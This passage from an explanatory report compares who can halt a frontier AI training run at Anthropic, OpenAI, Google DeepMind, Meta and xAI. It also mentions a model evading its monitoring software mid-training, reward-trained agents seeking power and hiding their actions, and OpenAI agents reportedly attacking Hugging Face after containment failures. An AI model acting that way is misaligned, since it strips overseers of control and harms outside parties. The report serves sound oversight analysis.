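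Appointing a replacement takes time even if the committee cooperates. The trustees have to agree on a candidate, who then has to accept the job, examine the evidence and attend a properly called meeting. This might take only days if the trustees had kept a list of willing candidates, but weeks would be more realistic without one. After Kreps left in May, his seat was empty for at least 138 days. As far as is known, nobody was trying to stop a training run in that period, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly trustees could act in an emergency. But the vacancy lasted longer than many training runs, and throughout it the trust lacked the director it needed for a majority.

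Only the directors can dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, and they would need the same majority that they need for a pause. In 2023, Anthropic's spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even after it elected most of the board. The prospectus did not add such a power, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

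Three directors in the minority could still demand the logs and test results themselves, because Delaware law lets any director inspect the company's records for a purpose related to the job. They could also resign. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose within four business days that a director has left over a disagreement about its operations or policies. Three resignations over a dangerous model would alarm customers, employees and regulators, and the threat of them might persuade Amodei to compromise. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that the incentive for transparency could be as powerful as the company's other mechanisms. But this pressure would work only on managers who cared about the reaction, and the run could continue in the meantime.

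### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to the Reuters report in KSL. Both come from outside the company's management, and neither made his career in AI research. By loops's count, the trust chose both. Narasimhan has experience of a comparable problem in drug development, where companies regularly halt expensive trials when patients are at risk. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines.

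Reports on the prospectus name the committee's members but do not describe any power to halt training. The board could grant that power by resolution, for example by authorising the two members to stop a run for 14 days while the full board considers the evidence. This would solve much of the timing problem, because two people can confer within an hour and would not have to persuade a founder first.

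The trust's three directors could not pass such a resolution alone, so the founders' support would be important at the start. The founders might agree to it when no particular model was at stake, and then find it awkward to withdraw their support during an emergency. Without such a grant, the committee can investigate a run and recommend a pause, but its two members hold only two of the board's seven votes.

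### Overriding the trust

Shareholders can override the trustees through the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter praised. Anthropic included it in case the experiment went wrong.

Critics objected to the same provision for years. They did not know how large the majority had to be, so they could not tell whether a few big investors might dissolve the trust once it became inconvenient. The charter did not specify the majority, and loops found no clause in the October version that let shareholders override the trust. The charter did allow the Class T share to become ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way around the trustees had to be in the agreement that governs the trust, which was not public.

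The reported threshold is 85% of the voting power. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust together with the employees. These two statements seem to conflict, because the founders have only 61.3% of the general vote. If an override used the same count, they would need a further:

85% − 61.3% = 23.7%.

That is about three-fifths of the votes the founders do not already have. Employees own some Class A shares, but probably not that many. The Class E shares may explain the difference. They give employees a vote on a limited set of special matters, and employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If an override is one of those matters, Class E votes would enlarge the total and could take the founders and employees past 85% without outside investors. The two claims would then be compatible, since 85% is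 the majority required and the founders and employees could supply it.

Outside investors cannot remove the trust against the founders' wishes on either count. On the general count, they have 38.7% between them, less than half of what they need. The earlier worry that Google or Amazon might dismantle the trust is now much weaker, because their Class N shares have almost no vote. Fried and Reiter's argument for the kill switch is also weaker, because investors can no longer use it alone.

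The people who can use the override now are the most likely to oppose the trustees in a dispute about training. Founders would have ordered the run, and employees would be carrying it out. Employees also own stock that a long pause could make less valuable. Some of them might support the trustees, particularly if they had seen the alarming behaviour themselves. An override would need most of them to think the trustees were wrong. It would also take some time unless the company's rules allow shareholders to act in writing, because Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice for a shareholder meeting.

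### When the founders leave

The balance of power will shift once most of the seven founders are gone, because the Class F share and the Class E shares will then expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. He also believes the company expects to develop transformative AI well before then, in which case the trust would gain its full power only after the most important decisions had been made.

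At that stage, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years, so that shareholders elect only about a third of the directors in any one year. Companies once used such staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but the arrangement could be a disadvantage for the trust. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove a director of a staggered board only for misconduct or a similar cause, and refusing to pause a training run would probably not qualify. The trust could still act quickly only if Anthropic's charter preserved its right to remove directors without giving a reason.

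The prospectus also covers what would happen if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, according to the Reuters report in KSL. These provisions formally protect the purpose, but the new owner's directors would interpret it.

### What the trustees have influenced

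The trustees can influence the company through advice, without winning a vote. Anthropic says the trust selects directors and also advises the board and managers on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. A chief executive may well take advice from people who choose several of his fellow directors, and outsiders would seldom hear about it.

The trustees are said to have had some influence on the limited release of Claude Mythos, the model whose training run Anthropic's staff had partly undone in February, but the public evidence for this is thin. Dario Amodei has cited the delay to Mythos among the decisions that cost Anthropic a great deal, along with strict filters on biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He did so in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's examples, as Mowshowitz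 relays them, do not mention the trustees.

The evidence that Anthropic was willing to delay a profitable model is stronger than the evidence that the trustees made it do so. Showing that the trust had real power would require a record of managers who wanted a wider release and gave way to the trustees. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but adds that other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

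Even if the trustees' advice was decisive, it concerned the release of Mythos, which Anthropic had already trained and could use internally. Staff had stepped in during training because they had the logs and the authority to act at once, both of which the trustees lacked.

### Critics and defenders

On the eve of the listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic", which accused Anthropic of using a reputation for safety to win trust while it retreated from its commitments. The economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl were among the signatories, according to Mint. One of their complaints was that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development on its own if safeguards were inadequate.

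That change was to the company's safety policy, not to the trust. It came two months before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board, so they could not have blocked it alone. But it removed a written promise that trustees could have held managers to. Without that promise, a trustee who wants a pause has to argue that the particular run is too dangerous, and cannot simply point out that the company is breaking its word.

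Other critics focus on the trust itself. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to investor influence, and says at least one of the trust's directors has shown no visible concern with catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz makes a similar but milder point, that the trust is a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The list of directors supports him, since the trust has chosen experienced executives, who know how to supervise a large company but would need help to recognise a model that was deceiving its testers.

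Anthropic has defended the design most strongly by arguing that it is stable. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and customers who asked that the same could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, whereas Anthropic's must take investors' interests into account. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, agreed that stability was essential but told TheWrap that a similar crisis was possible at Anthropic.

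This defence has some merit even for people who care only about safety. A company whose board might suddenly dismiss its leaders would struggle to raise money and keep its staff, and could fall behind a less careful competitor. Trustees who act only through directors also have to persuade several experienced people before anything drastic happens. This lowers the risk of a costly pause over a false alarm, but it also means the trustees may fail to stop a dangerous run.

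Anthropic justifies the founders' special share differently. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company's prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that the company may make decisions that hurt its financial performance. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so they have less to gain from a high share price than their holdings suggest. A founder who chose to pause a training run could ignore angry shareholders, because they would not have the votes to replace the directors who supported the founder.

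Founder control therefore makes a pause easier when the founders want one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can refuse when commercial pressure and the company's mission collide. It is now fairly clear that both the founders and the trust can refuse outside investors. The design is a much weaker check when the founders want to continue. They might sincerely believe that a competitor would do more harm if Anthropic fell behind, or that their staff could correct the model during the run. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. The trust's interests may also differ from the founders', and in that case the founders can keep a run going by refusing to consent to a seventh director.

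## OpenAI: a safety committee of the nonprofit board

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has written authority to stop the company from releasing a model. Whether it can also stop a training run depends largely on a contract that OpenAI had not published by September 2026. The committee can act without first replacing any directors, so it could intervene much faster than Anthropic's trustees if it knows about the danger and managers accept its authority.

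### From an advisory group to a release veto

OpenAI's board set up the committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training its next leading model. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board and that its first task would be a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (chief executive). Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, joined in June.

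Altman was therefore helping to review decisions for which he was responsible. Less than ten days earlier, OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had left the company complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products". In *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, Morris (2024) expected Altman's role on the committee to attract scrutiny because of those complaints.

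Altman left the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI made it independent of management and gave it authority to delay releases. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone as the other members. All four were OpenAI directors. The Verge Today compared the committee with Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on some content are binding on Meta, but noted that nobody on the Oversight Board is a director of Meta. The OpenAI board defined the committee's authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which is not public.

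Three months later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would run the company, and the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had already opened a review in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected, OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. Both officials accepted the revised plan in October 2025, on conditions that kept the committee within the nonprofit.

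### The Foundation and the company it controls

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that trains and sells the models. After the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It controls the company through separate Class N shares, which give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors.

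The Foundation can also remove those directors, but it shares that power with the other stockholders. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and policy advocates critical of the plan, explains that a two-thirds stockholder vote can remove a director. Stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board this way in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, and each share had one vote, the other stockholders would need about 90% of their own votes to succeed:

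66.7% ÷ 74% = 90.1%.

Investors angry about a pause would find that difficult, and the Foundation would choose the replacement.

The two boards have almost the same members, and Taylor chairs both. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Foundation directors who considered replacing the company's directors would mostly have been judging themselves. Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation's power over appointments would become "effectively meaningless" if directors who served on both boards put the company first. The attorneys general addressed this with annual training in which the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers teach the directors about their separate duties.

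Most of the company's directors must also be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Neither works for OpenAI, so both could meet a narrow definition of independence, even though a long interruption to OpenAI's work might affect their businesses.

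### Why Paul Christiano joined

In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. The Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he votes only on the nonprofit's board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, from 2017 to 2021, and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, but will take no part there in model evaluations or any matter concerning OpenAI.

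Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He argues that AI systems may soon automate AI research. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, who would make further improvements. He thinks the field could make more algorithmic progress within six months of full automation than it has in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

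His other concern is that training AI agents to pursue reward might lead them to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He took recent incidents as a sign that this danger was no longer only theoretical. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's practices. He listed slowing development as one of the steps a company could take without waiting for its competitors.

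Both dangers could develop before a release, so Christiano would need authority over training and internal use to address the risk that led him to join.

Christiano's appointment also came shortly before a deadline. Jennings required the Foundation to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board, including Kolter. Christiano is the second. California instead requires "at least one current NFP director", in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means already in office in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and OpenAI would have had to take an existing director off the company's board. If it means in office at the deadline, he meets both requirements.

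### What the committee can halt

The committee's clearest power is to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", under paragraph 11 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among Jennings's conditions. The committee can use this power even if a model is within the company's own risk limits, so managers cannot overturn its decision by showing that the model passed its tests.

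The terms on training are less definite. Paragraph 9 of the California memorandum authorises the committee to oversee and review safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". It also requires the Foundation and the company to have a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on those matters, in line with practice before the restructuring.

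The committee could argue that these provisions let it pause a run, because training is part of model development and continuing a run after the model has begun to evade its monitors is an action relating to safety. It could also describe a pause, such as an order that managers stop the run until the monitoring works, as a safety measure under paragraph 11.

Managers could reply that reviewing the company's practices is different from approving each run. Paragraph 11 gives halting a release as the committee's strongest power and does not mention halting training. The approval right is also tied to earlier practice, and the publicly known practice concerns releases. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing major model releases.

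The committee has the better argument if the contract defines safety decisions broadly, but outsiders cannot check because neither the contract nor the 2024 written consent is public. A sentence in either document requiring the committee's approval for large training runs would remove most of the doubt.

| Activity | Authority in the published terms |
|---|---|
| Public release | Explicit power to halt it |
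| A training run | Explicit power to oversee safety practices; a plausible but uncertain power to halt the run |
| Use inside the company | Power to oversee safety practices if the use counts as deployment; an uncertain power to halt it |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives some support for treating internal use as deployment, because it applies the word to certain AI agents that work only inside the company. But "release" normally means giving outsiders access, so the explicit power to halt probably does not cover internal use.

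### What members can weigh in a decision

The rule that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety issues also applies to the committee's decisions. The rule does not mention officers, so Altman has to follow it when he votes as a director, but it does not expressly cover his decisions as chief executive, which include most decisions about training. OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a safety or security issue. If managers treated continuing a troubling run as a matter of research scheduling, the committee would first have to persuade them that the rule applied.

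### Notice to the attorneys general, and what follows a breach

California's memorandum entitles the attorney general to hear about changes to the structure, but not about individual decisions on models.

| Event | Notice owed to California |
|---|---|
| A material change to the committee's authority | In advance, with no fixed period |
| The contract giving the committee its approval right, and material amendments to it | Promptly |
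| A change of control, a new company mission, a material cut to the Foundation's Class N rights, or moving either headquarters out of California | At least 21 days in writing before the Foundation consents |
| A dangerous training run, or managers' refusal to obey the committee | None specified |

The attorney general's office can also meet senior company staff every quarter and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The memorandum does not provide for regular meetings with the safety committee. If Kolter ordered a halt and managers ignored him, the attorney general might hear about it only if Kolter or someone else reported it.

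The memorandum sets no fine or automatic penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. A judge could presumably order the company to comply, but the attorney general would first have to learn of the breach and bring the case, and the training run would continue in the meantime.

Attorneys general have a second route because they supervise charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons, because its members would have breached their duty to the nonprofit's mission. The same reasoning would apply if the committee ignored a dangerous training run it had authority over. It would be harder to apply to managers who kept information from the committee, since the officials' authority over charities reaches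 the company only through the Foundation.

The Foundation's board may also decide to give up its Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's control. That would probably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety, but their value in such a case would depend on how he or his successor used the notice period.

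### How a decision reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The process has four steps:

1. Staff test the model and report what it can do. They also report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees, reviews the reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards.
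3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand more information. If necessary, "the Board" can reverse the decision or order a different course.

Management controls the first three steps. It appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, chooses the group's chair and can act without waiting for the group's advice. The group tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible for routine problems, but it gives the group a reason to look for alternatives to stopping a run.

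The framework provides for reversing management's decisions only at the fourth step, and it gives that power to the board, not the committee. When OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, "the board" meant the nonprofit's board. The company has had its own board since the restructuring, and the framework does not specify which of the two can overrule the chief executive. This matters little for releases, because the attorneys general's terms let the committee act on its own. For a training run, managers could argue that the committee has to take its concerns to a board.

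The framework also does not require managers to wait for the committee before they act. In practice, the committee does seem to review releases in advance. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that it had met no resistance when it used its authority.

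Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee can influence management. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. Managers did not resist, so the testimony shows little about what would happen if they did. Kolter did not describe the committee stopping a training run.

Under the framework, concerns about a training run can come before the committee in a few ways, but no rule requires OpenAI to refer them there while the run is under way. If OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk during development, it will select a checkpoint to assess before the model is finished. If a model reaches Critical capability, the company has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The chief executive still makes the final decision. In an emergency, the advisory group's chair can work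 with management on an immediate response, and the committee has no defined role in that process either.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would extend the Preparedness Framework across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was under way. The announcement covered monitoring, alignment and security, but it did not give the safety committee a new role or change who makes the final decision.

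The April 2025 version was still in force the following month, according to Not For Private Gain. By then it was overdue for an update. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached Critical capability, but it classified Astra as Critical before making that update. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis published after the 2025 revision, had already noted that the company had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was therefore improvising safeguards for Astra when it needed them.

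A new framework could strengthen the committee considerably, for example by requiring its approval before a Critical model resumes training. But management controls the drafting. As with other decisions under the framework, the advisory group recommends changes and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

OpenAI follows a different process for its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators in May 2026. Its lawyers manage the updates and present important ones to the committee "for oversight" rather than for approval. Critics say this document is weaker because it leaves out the promise to halt development of Critical models. OpenAI (2026) had already said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The promise therefore still stands, but breaking it would not in itself expose OpenAI to the penalties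 that California attaches to the regulatory document.

### A committee's order compared with the power to appoint directors

In the earlier example of a model that starts to evade its monitoring software during reinforcement learning, Kolter could gather OpenAI's committee on a call and issue an order the same day. The order might stop the learners and the rollout workers, allow engineers to study the saved checkpoint, and bar a restart until the monitoring software passed a new test. Anthropic's trustees might need weeks to win a majority of the board, and because they can only appoint directors, they could not impose such terms themselves.

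The advantage shrinks if managers dispute the committee's authority over training. The Foundation could then try to enforce its contract or replace the company's directors, but either step would probably need a majority of the Foundation's board. Kolter and Christiano have only two votes on that board, and most of its members also serve on the company's board. The other Foundation directors could honestly conclude that continuing the run served the mission.

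The committee's authority is harder to remove than that of an ordinary board committee. Under California's memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" its power over releases, so the board would breach the agreement if it voted to abolish that power. The committee's members have less protection. Kolter, the chair, has no guaranteed term, and the Foundation's board could probably replace him with another director, as long as the new chair did not sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, choose their own successors.

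OpenAI's committee also depends more heavily on managers to refer matters to it. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same safety information as its directors. But if managers have not told the directors about a problem, he might not know which logs to request. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

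The Foundation could reduce this dependence without changing the agreement. The company has to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could ask for a few engineers who have access to training logs and report directly to Kolter. As of September 2026, there was no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff.

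### Criticisms and OpenAI's replies

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified that the committee had delayed models, which weakens this objection but does not address the narrower concern that part-time directors without staff cannot follow fast-moving training runs.

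Taylor added to that concern at the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research, so the remark does not prove that he rejects the committee's role. But he chairs both boards, and if he sees the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker, it may be slow to hire the technical staff that oversight requires.

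The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed. It will receive additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its directors would not personally receive the money, and the committee may not weigh stockholders' returns in a safety decision. But a director could sincerely believe that a larger endowment would cure more diseases and so serve the mission, and the rule against considering profit does not fully exclude that argument.

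Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor, worries that the directors have too much power. He told Gioino that they are no more constrained than the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. He does not expect them to do anything drastic soon, partly because the two boards overlap so closely, but he thinks their successors might. If OpenAI appointed more directors like Christiano to the Foundation's board alone, it would satisfy the critics who want stronger oversight but increase the risk of the drastic action that Fried fears.

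OpenAI has answered some of these criticisms. In a letter to Bonta during his review, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to. It did not respond when CalMatters, whose report Route Fifty carried, asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence. Its most substantial reply is the appointment of Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation presented as someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. He gives the committee expertise in the dangers of training, which Anthropic's current trustees appear to lack. Christiano wrote that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. OpenAI could let outsiders verify the committee's authority over training by publishing the contract that defines it.

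## Developers without an independent body, and what outside rules require

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee. At all three, executives decide whether a training run continues, and one or two founders control most of the votes that elect the board that oversees those executives. Their published safety frameworks do not give anyone outside the company the right to pause a run.

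### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is part of Google, a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet. Demis Hassabis runs the lab and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Either could order a halt to a training run. Several internal groups review the lab's work. Google (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describe four of them.

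| Group | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind staff | Approves model releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president | Checks projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind | Studies extreme risks from future systems |
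| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Advises Alphabet's board and management |

Only the first group has a stated veto, which covers releases. The Futures Council is the only group with members from outside management, but Google says its job is to offer "perspectives and recommendations". It could still be useful in an emergency, because a director who heard about a dangerous training run through the council could take it to the full board.

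Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates release from training more plainly than most such documents. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. If a model could seriously help with a cyberattack, for example, Google must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before offering it to outsiders. The framework requires this "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development.

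Further development is subject to one condition. Google must protect the model's weights from theft and tampering to a recommended level of security, or decide that its existing protection is adequate. If a model began to evade its monitoring software during reinforcement learning, Google could still meet this condition and keep training.

The timing of the tests also favours finishing the run. Google fully assesses a new model before its first external deployment, and checks later versions for new capabilities after a round of post-training. It may examine checkpoints earlier, and managers can stop a run at any time, but the framework does not require them to. It leaves decisions about risk to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework, welcomes its stricter security standard but calls the governance section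 thin and the external accountability limited.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Both are directors, but neither is the chief executive or has a majority alone. If they agree, they can replace directors over a decision to stop a training run or let it continue.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

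DeepMind's founders spent years trying to avoid running their lab without an independent body. They asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of its technology before selling the London company to Google in 2014. They then negotiated for a legal structure that would give the lab more autonomy. One of their proposals was a structure that nonprofit groups use, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report. They argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

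Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over and DeepMind would stay as it was. A board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of its work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, which tied the researchers more closely to Google's products.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Google owned the company and paid for its research, and DeepMind had lost about £477 million in 2019. Google would have given up control of a laboratory it was still expected to fund. Anthropic's founders planned their own independent body in 2021, the year DeepMind's talks failed. They could do so because they had not yet sold control to anyone.

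It is hard to know whether independence would have created a right to pause training. A nonprofit structure would have moved the final decision from Google's executives to DeepMind's own board, but much would then have depended on who sat on that board and whether Hassabis could choose them. DeepMind would also have needed money and chips, most likely from Google.

### Meta: two executives and a condition on training

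Meta is clearer than Google about who decides. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the main responsibility to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer. They assign each model a risk level and can demand more tests or stronger safeguards before release. The Chief AI Officer must approve deployment. Meta's board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance in general, but the framework gives it no part in decisions about particular models. Employees' reports of breaches of the framework will go to the company's compliance function and the same two executives.

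Meta's framework goes further than Google's on training. A model reaches the "Critical" level if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if the model would make one possible and no safeguard could prevent this after release. Meta promises to continue developing such a model only after confirming that the safeguards it has put in place reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The company says work would probably have to stop in the meantime, because protecting the weights would mean restricting access so tightly that the wider team could no longer work on the model.

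Meta's framework sets a real condition for halting a training run, but the executives responsible for the company's AI programme decide whether a run has met it. Meta has also softened the wording. In version 1.1, it wrote that if a model reached the critical level and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". The matching sentence in version 2 refers to a table of measures, which allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". An executive who took both versions seriously would often reach the same decision under either, but under version 2 an executive who wanted to continue could argue about what is acceptable.

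Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive and holds about 61% of the shareholder votes. He can stop a run himself or overrule a subordinate who has stopped one. He can also replace directors who interfere.

### xAI: from benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

Elon Musk incorporated xAI, which makes the Grok models, in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's counterpart to the public benefit corporation. CNBC, citing state records, reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable mission, and one of his lawyers still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing a year after the change.

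Losing its benefit status had a limited effect on xAI's ability to pause a training run. That status had never let anyone outside the board stop a run, and without it the directors could still have defended a pause as good business. The acquisition of xAI by SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, in February 2026 mattered more, because SpaceX's management and board now have ultimate authority over Grok's training.

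In the safety framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to proceed with developing a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The framework does not name the person or committee that decides this. It lists three responses xAI may use to keep the risks acceptable, none of which is stopping a training run: limiting some features to trusted users, adding controls for particular kinds of customer, and reassessing the risks. Elsewhere, xAI reserves the option of temporarily shutting down a system if keeping it running would unjustifiably raise a risk. Managers could apply this option to a training run if they wanted to.

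Musk held about 85% of SpaceX's votes before its initial public offering, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. Most of those votes came from Class B shares, which have ten votes each. He owned about 94% of that class. Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, report that only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive or from the board. Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, told them this is uncommon. Usually the board can dismiss the chief executive, and a controlling shareholder protects himself by being able to replace the board.

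Other shareholders would also struggle to challenge a decision in court. SpaceX is a Texas company, and Mint reports that it uses a Texas provision blocking lawsuits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Mint gave as the expected minimum, the threshold would be:

3% × $1.5 trillion = $45 billion.

An Anthropic shareholder needs about $2 million of stock to enforce the company's public purpose. SpaceX also requires arbitration and bars investors from bringing class actions.

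### Can a controlling founder pause faster than a committee?

Musk or Zuckerberg could end a training run with one phone call, while a committee has to reach its members, show them the evidence and take a vote. That speed does not necessarily make founder control safer in an emergency.

A founder's speed in halting a run comes from being chief executive and has little to do with owning shares. Sam Altman could make the same call at OpenAI, where he has no controlling vote. Page and Brin have one at Alphabet, but they would be slower than Pichai, its chief executive, because they would have to persuade him or go through the board. Delaware law would also allow Alphabet's board to authorise a single independent director in advance to halt a run, and that director could act as quickly as any founder. Engineers on duty can be faster still, as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for top-priority alerts shows.

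A controlling founder's main advantage is being better able to continue a pause once it starts to cost money. Investors who objected to a two-month pause could not vote Zuckerberg out, and at SpaceX even the directors could not dismiss Musk. Anthropic's founders obtained similar protection through their special share. A hired chief executive without such protection might restart a run early to keep the job, or might never pause it.

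The same protection applies when a founder wrongly decides to continue a run. At SpaceX, the decision depends almost entirely on Musk's judgment. Meta's directors could in principle order a halt or dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then elect a different board. Alphabet is in a better position because control is divided. If Pichai refused to stop a dangerous run, the board could overrule him, and Page and Brin would have to act together to punish the directors for it.

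Musk's history shows that a founder who is worried about AI won't necessarily stop training it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He incorporated xAI the same month. The two decisions may be consistent, since someone can want every developer to stop and still prefer to compete if the others continue. But a founder who reasons this way will keep training while competitors do, which is when an independent body might want a pause.

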